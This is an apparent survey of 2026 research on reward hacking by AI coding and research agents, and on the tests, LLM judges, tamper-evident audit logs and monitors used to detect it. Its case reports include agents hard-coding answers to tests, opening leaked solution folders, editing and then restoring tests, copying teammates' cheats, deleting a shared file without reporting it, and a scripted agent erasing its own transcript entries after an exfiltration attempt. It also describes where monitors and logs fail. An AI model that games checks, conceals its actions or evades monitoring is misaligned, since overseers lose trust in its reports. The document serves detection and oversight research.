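The exploit rate for twelve models averaged 17.2% over sequences of three games, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in 34.8% of sequences on average, but edited the opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions 60% of the time and edited them 5.7% of the time. A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on which exploits the experimenter planted.

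Harder games led to more reward hacking for most models, as in Thaman's benchmark. In longer sequences of Wordle games, agents often took several games to find the hidden solution, and once they had used it they almost always used it again. Forbidding reward hacking made it less frequent for all five models in that experiment but did not eliminate it. Telling models that their existence depended on winning had little effect.

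### Warnings that do or don't name the exploit

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to real command-line work. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used benchmark for agents, and added an `admin/` folder to each workspace. The folder contains the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. File-system watchers flag any access to these files.

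Five agents attempted every task with the original prompt and with four versions that added increasingly specific warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the warnings as a developer would hope.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| There may be a vulnerability, avoid it | 15.9% |
| There may be an information leak, don't exploit it | 5.7% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% |
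| Don't read the contents of `admin/` | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro responded much less to the warnings. It accessed the files in 47.7% of runs without a warning and 59.8% with the vaguest one, though the difference could be due to chance. Even when the prompt named the folder, it accessed the files in 16.3% of runs. Under the same instruction, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder, then reasoned that this was acceptable because the prompt only prohibited reading them.

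Roth and colleagues point out that the vague warning is the realistic case, because a developer can't name an exploit that nobody has found yet. A developer who knows about a leaked folder can simply delete it.

An automatic flag shows that the agent accessed a file, but not that it cheated. The folder's README explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, copied the exact behaviour they required, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Someone relying on the score would still want to reject that run. An agent that searches every file in its workspace for a word could also trigger the flag without using what it finds.

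The flags also miss every exploit that the experimenters didn't plant. This is a serious gap because Terminal Bench has exploits of its own. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that models told to look for reward hacks found them in 47 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. It also reports that some tasks had several independent exploits, so blocking one could leave others open. Roth and colleagues used a later version in which the maintainers had revised 28 tasks, but they still describe their rates as lower bounds.

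Which models cheat most depends on the kind of exploit. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models they tested on two other benchmarks. On the impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues, all four cheated 78% to 100% of the time. On EvilGenie, a set of mostly solvable programming problems, none cheated more than 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on the impossible tasks.

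### Hidden tests from the same pool

Developers also need to detect exploits they did not plant. They can add success criteria, such as requiring a solution to pass hidden tests as well as the visible ones, or to satisfy an LLM judge. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these two criteria with a simple check for edits to the test files.

One experiment used 154 hard contest problems. The agent could read and edit the visible tests, while a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, stayed hidden. The judge read only the problem and the final solution. People reviewed the solutions that the automatic methods flagged.

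On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of runs and Claude Code in 2.1%. Claude Code also wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7% of runs. These use a rule that works for many test cases but does not solve the problem, such as calculating the answer exactly for small inputs and returning zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count these as reward hacking, because they may be the agent's best effort.

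File-edit detection was of little use. It flagged Gemini six times on these problems, but none of the edits produced an undeserved pass. In five cases, the agent had deleted test files after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the testing script, but its solution was also correct under the original script.

Hidden tests caught every hard-coded solution that had passed the visible tests on these 145 problems, but they did worse on heuristics. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the hidden tests. This is not surprising when the hidden tests come from the same pool as the visible ones. If a program is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the inputs in that pool, it passes $m$ randomly chosen hidden tests with a probability of about

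$$(1-p)^m.$$

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has about a 60% chance of passing ten randomly drawn tests. If the whole pool contains few inputs on which a heuristic fails, drawing more tests from that pool will not help much in detecting it.

Including the problems with flawed tests, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Treating every hidden-test failure as cheating would therefore misclassify the four honest attempts, but it was still correct to reject all 14 solutions because even the honest programs didn't work.

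The best LLM judges made no mistakes on the problems with sound tests, and GPT-5 made only one, when it flagged a legitimate solution as a hack. Gabor and colleagues therefore conclude that hidden tests add little to a judge. But the judge comparison included only 12 confirmed reward hacks. People also did not systematically review the solutions that no method had flagged, so an exploit missed by every method would not have counted as an error. Short contest programs are also easy to judge, and Zhong and colleagues found that judges did much worse on larger software projects.

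The judges did worse on nine problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. GPT-5 missed two reward hacks and made two false accusations there. It couldn't see the tests, so a program that deliberately matched an incorrect test looked like an honest mistake.

### Hidden tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests of a different kind and found much larger failures. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while most hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The written specification says users will combine features in this way.

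If a program $c$ passes a share $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ of the visible tests and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ of the hidden ones, its reward-hacking gap is

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gaps varied widely. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search methods, including one based on autoresearch. Larger projects had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

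Four programs illustrate how much the meaning of a gap can vary.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from a lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler developed under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The lookup table is plainly a reward hack. Codex computed the outputs of the visible test programs in advance and stored them in 2,900 lines of code that did no compiling. The search had already found a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but selected the lookup table because it had a higher visible score. If the harness had also required improvements to carry over to the hidden tests, it would have rejected the lookup table, which scored 0% on them.

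The database is harder to classify. Its features each worked alone but didn't share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking, and they found such failures much more common than deliberate exploits. These failures look to me more like incomplete work that the visible tests didn't catch.

The term "reward hacking" fits the gap even less well for the supervised compiler, which Claude built without ever using this benchmark. It compiled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the test suite used in its development contained only valid ones. A gap of zero doesn't prove good work either, since a program that fails every visible and hidden test also has no gap.

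When agents were shown more of the combined tests, the database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the C compiler's rose by 25 points. The database has only 11 hidden tests, so its 26-point drop amounts to about three tests. Zhao and colleagues think that more visible tests help when an agent could already combine the features but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when combining them is hard.

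Asking agents to look for their own reward hacks was no more reliable here than in *BAITBENCH*. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where agents tried to speed up programs for graphics processors, reviewing their progress after each apparent improvement reduced the reward-hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. But on ten algorithm-design problems, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

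### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Hidden tests appear nearly redundant in EvilGenie and essential in SpecBench, but the results are compatible because the benchmarks use different kinds of hidden tests and tasks. EvilGenie draws its hidden tests at random from the same pool as its visible ones, so both sets have mostly the same gaps. SpecBench's hidden tests check something its visible tests leave out. A judge can also read a whole contest solution and recognize a hard-coded answer, while a missing connection between parts of a 50,000-line program is much harder to spot by reading than by running a query that needs it.

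The benchmarks also differ in how they treat an honest program that fails a hidden test. Gabor and colleagues measure whether the agent cheated, so flagging that program as a cheat would be a false positive. Zhao and colleagues would include its failure in the gap.

A held-out split can have the same weakness as EvilGenie's hidden tests. *BAITBENCH* exposes the entity shortcut because its held-out split contains only new entities. If the experimenters had held out random rows from the existing entities, averaging each entity's training targets would have worked just as well on those rows, and the result would have seemed to confirm the inflated score. A hidden test adds much protection only if the developer has some idea of how the model or program will be used and how the visible score might mislead.

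An LLM judge can notice a suspicious method even when the submission passes the hidden tests. But it may miss bugs in a large program, and text in the submission might persuade it to approve bad work. Such text doesn't affect hidden tests, but they only cover the cases someone thought to write. Since the two tend to fail for different reasons, requiring a submission to pass both should let through fewer bad results than adding more judges or more tests. None of these experiments measures how much better the combination is on large projects.

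### Current models

The agents in most of these experiments are already old. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with results for newer agents. Its reward-hacking measure covers 20 models and is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

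Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Many of the experiments above define reward hacking in a way that excludes this behaviour, so their rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

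| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of about 4% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would also score 4%. A developer would need the results for each scenario to spot that pattern, which is useful to know because a model that always cheats on one kind of job is easy to keep away from that job.

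The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. So newer models can cheat much less on the same scenarios, but a low average doesn't rule out a high rate on a different kind of exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated in at most 2% of the EvilGenie problems but opened the planted folder in about a third of the Terminal Bench tasks when the prompt gave no warning.

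## Tests of audit logs and of the monitors that read them

Hidden tests, and judges that read only the finished solution, can't detect changes an agent made and then undid. In three runs described in *Truthgate*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited a failing test to make it pass, ran the tests, and then restored the file. The final files showed nothing unusual, but the log of the agent's tool calls contained the edit. Such an edit can be innocent, for instance to check whether the remaining tests pass, but a reviewer can judge that only if the log includes the edit.

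### What a log has to record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in a log, and fidelity, the share of necessary details that the log keeps for each action. A log that lists every database query but omits the search terms and results has good coverage but poor fidelity. An autoresearch log could have the same flaw if it records only commands, because `python train.py` looks the same whether the script trains a model or prints an invented score. The log also needs the script's contents at the time the command ran.

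*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action: what the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, what material the agent had consulted, which software versions were in use, and which other agent asked for the action. For reward hacking, the most useful fields are probably what ran, what changed and what the agent had consulted, because they can reveal a tampered timer, an edited test or a leaked answer file.

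Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to store it. Omitting it makes reward hacking harder to catch. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor, at a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate runs. The monitor caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's full reasoning, 62% when the reasoning had no explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the tool calls and their outputs.

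### Where the log comes from

An agent's own experiment notes can help it plan its next attempt, but they are not evidence of the work they describe. In *BAITBENCH*, agents that had to keep such notes still reward hacked in most runs. In 5 of 40 runs in a *Truthgate* pilot, the agent's first command wrote both its solution and a report that the tests passed, before it had run any tests. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected the report. Only the log of tool calls showed that the original claim was unfounded.

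Even a complete transcript adds little safety if it is stored on the machine where the agent works, because the agent can edit it. *Truthgate* shows this with a scripted agent that read a planted password, tried to send it out, and then deleted both steps from its transcript. Simple keyword checks, standing in for an LLM judge, found nothing in the edited transcript but caught the theft in a copy that the harness kept elsewhere. Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity in the 40 pilot runs and never touched the transcript, but it never looked for the file either, so the runs are weak evidence of what it would do if it noticed the opportunity.

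The harness can also get the record wrong. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps from refused replies, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

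### What chained hashes can reveal

A hash chain makes each log entry depend on the previous one, so that later changes leave a mismatch. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are practically impossible to forge, but small numbers are enough to show the principle. Give each event a code $c_i$, start with $h_0 = 0$, and calculate each entry's hash as

$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + c_i) \bmod 97,$$

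where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97.

| Entry | Event | Code | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the tests | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent edits a test | 47 | 34 |
| 3 | Agent runs the tests, which pass | 30 | 74 |

If someone later rewrites entry 2 to record that the agent edited its own solution (code 21), the formula gives a hash of 8 for that entry, but the log contains 34. If they also replace the 34 with 8, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash should then be 86 instead of 74. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch.

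However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, and cutting off the last entry also leaves a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of its latest hash kept elsewhere. If that copy is 74 and the log's last hash is now 86, someone has changed the log. A digital signature gives similar protection as long as the agent can't access the signing key. Verification of one of *Truthgate*'s signed logs failed after four entries were removed, even though the file's hashes had been corrected.

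The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built provides this protection with little overhead, adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or roughly 5 seconds and 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. It caught every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests without a false alarm. But the researchers say they do not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

If the test edit in the example never reached the recorder, the log would contain only the first and third events, with hashes 12 and 17. The chain would be valid, the copy kept elsewhere would also show 17, and any signature would verify. An agent that had never edited the test would have left the same log.

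Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in one history and false in the other, any rule that uses only those records will be wrong in one case unless it returns "undecidable". The solution is a second record, kept by a system the action has to pass through. In their invented example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. Even then, the fourth email might have come from a person using the same account. They also note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

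Dai and colleagues tested both parts of this argument. They had a harness keep a hash chain of its own log, and made it omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They then kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. In runs with GPT-5.5, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations. On 84 unaltered records, the only discrepancies were the real gaps left by SWE-agent.

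Careful reading was much less effective. The LLM that best distinguished altered records from originals detected 49% of the alterations in another set of records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. But the second log can't capture the text of a run's final tool output, only whether the process reported success. In an autoresearch run, that output could well be the score.

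### Three Claude models on impossible tasks

*Truthgate* used a log kept outside the agent's container to study cheating on Zhong and colleagues' impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. The container had no network access. A program on the host machine signed a record of every tool call, and the operating system counted attempts to use the network. After the container stopped, the host copied out the agent's files and ran the tests in a fresh container.

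The experimenter registered the hypotheses, prompts and scoring rules before each paid study, and the harness would not start if the prompts or scoring rules had changed. This makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Several registered predictions were wrong, including the prediction that an LLM judge would miss cheats caught by fixed rules applied to the log.

| Model | Cheating on one-off tasks | Cheating on all impossible tasks |
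|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 1.7% |

The overall rates are half the one-off rates because no model passed a conflicting task. Every cheat was a special case written into the solution. Haiku is the smallest of the three models, but it solved 57 of 60 original tasks, so its low rate is probably not because it was too weak to write a special case.

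The agents disclosed their cheating when asked. After each run, a final prompt asked the agent to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cases of cheating in this part of the study, the agent's report named the special case. Without that prompt, Sonnet mentioned it in none of 47 cases, Opus in none of 5 and Haiku in 2 of 3. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while working, so their silence doesn't show that they were hiding anything. The prompt also invited disclosure, and agents might be less frank in a report written to impress someone, but asking adds only one message to a run.

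An LLM judge caught all 55 cheats from the final reports alone, so the full log did not help it find more. Fixed rules applied to the log caught only 27, because they looked for exact values copied from the tests and missed special cases written in other ways. The log was more useful for finding things the final report and code left out, such as temporary test edits and attempts to use the network. But these were short programs with one kind of cheat, and an agent that skipped a training run or read a leaked answer might disclose it less readily.

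### Telling an agent that someone is watching

The largest effect in *Truthgate* came from adding one sentence to the prompt. Sonnet worked on the same 60 one-off tasks under each condition.

| Added sentence | Runs with cheating | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 | 64% |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 73% |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 73% |
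| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 | 95% |

Sonnet's performance on 30 original tasks hardly changed, though a sample that small could only reveal a large loss.

The harness logged every run, including those without a notice, so the reduction came from the notice and not from the log itself. The most effective notice didn't mention an observer. The notices may therefore have worked by reminding Sonnet what counted as acceptable rather than by making it expect to be caught, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. There is also little reason to expect the same effect elsewhere, since the validity rule in *BAITBENCH* lowered reward hacking by only about six percentage points.

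Half the cheats had appeared by the agent's fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. A monitor that waits for a long series of failed tests would therefore often intervene too late.

A notice could also push cheating into places where the agent thinks nobody is looking. To test this, the experimenter told Sonnet that the session was recorded but also gave it a private shell, falsely described as unrecorded and unreviewed. Sonnet cheated in 4 of 60 runs, compared with 6 in new runs with the recording notice alone and 24 in new runs with no notice. Sonnet did not use the private shell for any of the 4 cheats. It mostly used that shell for brute-force searches and reading the tests.

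The result makes a full return to the original cheating rate very unlikely, but the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that large. Hiding the commands would also have done little to conceal Sonnet's cheating, because the special case was still visible in the submitted code. A stronger test would use an exploit that leaves traces only in the log, such as reading an answer file.

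### Finding one bad command among hundreds

Autoresearch runs are much longer than the *Truthgate* runs, which ended after at most 30 turns. HackBench, which Li and colleagues at Meta released in October 2026, tests whether LLM monitors can find the exact commands that make up a hack in these longer runs. It contains 169 trajectories from 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median trajectory has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack, and is more than a million characters long.

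Agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, so only 41 of the trajectories contain natural hacks. For the other 128, Li and colleagues had GLM-5.2 insert hacking commands into real runs and change later outputs to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled their disagreements.

The scores depend on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. Suppose a run contains four hacking commands and a monitor flags five commands, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. F1 combines the two so that a low value in either pulls the score down:

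$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

HackBench calculates all three figures for each run, averages each one over the 169 runs, and reports the averages out of 100. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1, at 64.88.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
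| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

Opus 5's average F1 is lower than both its average precision and its average recall, which can happen when precision and recall differ within individual runs. For example, if precision is 100 and recall is 50 in one run, and the reverse in another, both averages are 75 but the average F1 is 67.

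An F1 of about 65 may be more useful than it sounds. In a run with one hack, a monitor that flags the hack and one innocent command scores 67, and a person could check both commands in minutes. But a monitor can also get the same average by answering perfectly in two-thirds of runs and missing every hack in the rest. The averages don't distinguish between these cases, and the difference matters to a developer.

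Li and colleagues also filtered the natural hacks, using GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates that people then checked. The benchmark therefore omits any natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, which could make the monitors, especially GPT-5.6 Sol, look better than they are.

### False alarms on honest runs

All 169 trajectories in HackBench contain a hack, so it did not measure how often a monitor flags a run without one. Its precision figures account only for innocent commands flagged in those 169 runs.

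If 20 of 1,000 runs contained a hack, a monitor that performed as GPT-5.4 did in *Terminal Wrench* would flag 49 of the 980 honest runs. It would also flag about 16 of the hacked runs if it could read the agent's reasoning, or about 9 if it saw only actions and outputs. The judge in *Truthgate* flagged a smaller share of honest passes, 5 of 202. In all five, the agent had actually done something a reviewer might want to see, such as trying to install software without network access.

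Honest failures are harder to classify than honest successes, because a mistake, like an exploit, can raise the score above what the work deserves. To measure this, Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had an agent reconcile delivery records and scored it on the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying it, undoing any such change to the final result, and checking whether the score fell. Of 60 runs by a small Llama model, 14 contained an attempted exploit and 35 were honest failures.

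| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's prompt mostly led to fewer missed exploits but more false accusations. The fixed rules did best because they described exactly the two known exploits. Kezendirane then scripted a new exploit, in which the agent added easy extra orders to raise the share marked complete. The rules didn't cover it, and Gemini flagged none of 30 such runs, though it usually described the action correctly. A prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress didn't help. The main comparison included only 14 exploit attempts, so its exact rates are uncertain, but Gemini's failure on the new exploit suggests that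 a monitor can correctly describe an exploit in a log without flagging it.

Longer logs may make reward hacking even harder to recognise. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared detectors on several collections of honest and hacked responses. The four best general-purpose judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two collections with long tool-use trajectories than on the other open-ended collections.

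### When agents read each other's records

Agents that work in teams often share a record to build on each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that such a record can also spread cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on impossible coding tasks, with instructions not to special-case or bypass the tests. They could open a file of code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because one test was wrong, the harness labelled every correct solution "rejected" and every successful cheat "accepted".

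Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected in the record from the start.

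In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 (34%) still cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw no cheat. In Vaid's other experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate when it saw no cheat ranged from zero to 44%, depending largely on whether the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The 34% therefore doesn't show how much seeing a rejected cheat adds to cheating, and the tests with changed labels are stronger evidence for their finding that the wording of a record matters.

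The effect also varied greatly by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

A similar case arose without a planted cheat. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found an exploit in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. In another incident, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents that found a shared message board were probably already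 looking for ways to cheat, so exposure isn't always the cause of such behaviour.

### Who should be able to read a log

If an audit log has enough detail for a reviewer to reconstruct an exploit, another agent that reads the log can copy the exploit, even if it is marked as rejected. Reviewers and monitors should therefore have access to the full log, but the agents doing the work should not.

Agents can still have a filtered record of earlier work. The benchmark-writing system of Li and colleagues gives its research agent read-only copies of earlier attempts and verdicts, but withholds the judges' reasoning, raw system logs and the results of outside solvers. Vaid recommends labelling a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The timing of warnings also matters. When an honest teammate warned about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in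 the record had no label, but 82% did if it had already been labelled as accepted.

Starting a new agent for each problem may also limit the spread of cheating. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% for agents that had not seen an accepted cheat.

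Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading. Removing them wouldn't stop agents from finding a cheat independently, as a third of the agents in one experiment did in the first round, when the record was empty. Hiding every failed attempt would make agents repeat honest mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to share honest failures and withhold anything a monitor flags, but any cheat the monitor misses would still reach every agent that reads the record.

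## Training experiments with audits and penalties

If a monitor misses a cheat during reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for it, and training can make the model more likely to cheat the same way in later rounds. Each undetected repeat is rewarded too, which reinforces the behaviour further.

Experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They deliberately left a flaw in the grader that let an answer replace the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to exploit the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked 79% of a separate set of problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway.

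### How GRPO uses rewards

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models on automatic scores. The model writes a group of $K$ answers to the same problem, and a grader gives each one a reward $r_i$. Training compares each reward with the group's average, $\bar r$. The difference is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

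Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers hack the grader and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each hack has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

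### Setting the penalty

Suppose a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns a smaller reward $b$. A monitor catches each hack with probability $p$ and replaces its reward with $c$. On average, a hack that fools the grader then earns

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,c.$$

The obvious choice is $c=b$, which treats a caught hack as a failure. The average becomes

$$b + (1-p)(a-b),$$

which is greater than $b$ for every $p$ below 1. However good the monitor is, hacking still pays better than failing unless it catches every hack.

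Setting $c = 2b-a$ puts a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. The average is then

$$b + (1-2p)(a-b),$$

which equals $b$ at $p=1/2$ and is lower whenever the monitor catches more than half the hacks. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a failure earns 0 and the averages for hacking are as follows.

| Share of hacks caught | Caught hack earns 0 | Caught hack earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
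| 33% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.80 |

A model that can sometimes solve the problem honestly has less reason to hack. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, its average reward in this example is $q$. With the penalty of −1, hacking earns a higher average reward only if $q < 1-2p$. A monitor that catches a third of hacks removes the incentive to hack on problems the model solves at least 34% of the time, but not on harder ones. This fits the higher exploit rates that Thaman found on harder tasks.

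In theory, a larger penalty can make up for a weak monitor. If the monitor catches only 10% of hacks, a caught hack must score −9 for hacking to do no better on average than failing. But an honest pass flagged by mistake would then lose 10 points instead of 1, so a few mistaken flags could discourage a lot of good work.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

The researchers who built the LeetCode environment ran into the first problem in an experiment with a simulated monitor of 90% accuracy. A pass earned 3.5, while a failure or a caught hack earned 0.5. A hack therefore earned an average of

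$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

still more than a failure, and in one run the model learned to hack at a high rate. The researchers calculated that a reward of −0.5 for a caught hack would have lowered the average to −0.1. Under the $2b-a$ rule, a caught hack would earn −2.5 and the average would be −1.9.

They also compared penalties with screening, which discards flagged answers before the model learns from them. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some hacking survived screening because the model, though it never learned from a successful hack, did learn from correct answers that also replaced the test function. It replaced the function more often as training went on.

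With imperfect monitors, the difference was larger. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties. One monitor was an LLM judge that classified only about half the answers correctly during training but flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts protected the model, whereas screening failed in two of three runs. In one failed run, the judge flagged nearly every answer, so the few hacks it missed made up much of the remaining training data.

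Screening harmed honest performance slightly less than penalties did. With equally accurate monitors, coding accuracy was about 2.3 percentage points higher under screening. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest answer, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty trains the model to avoid whatever the answer contained.

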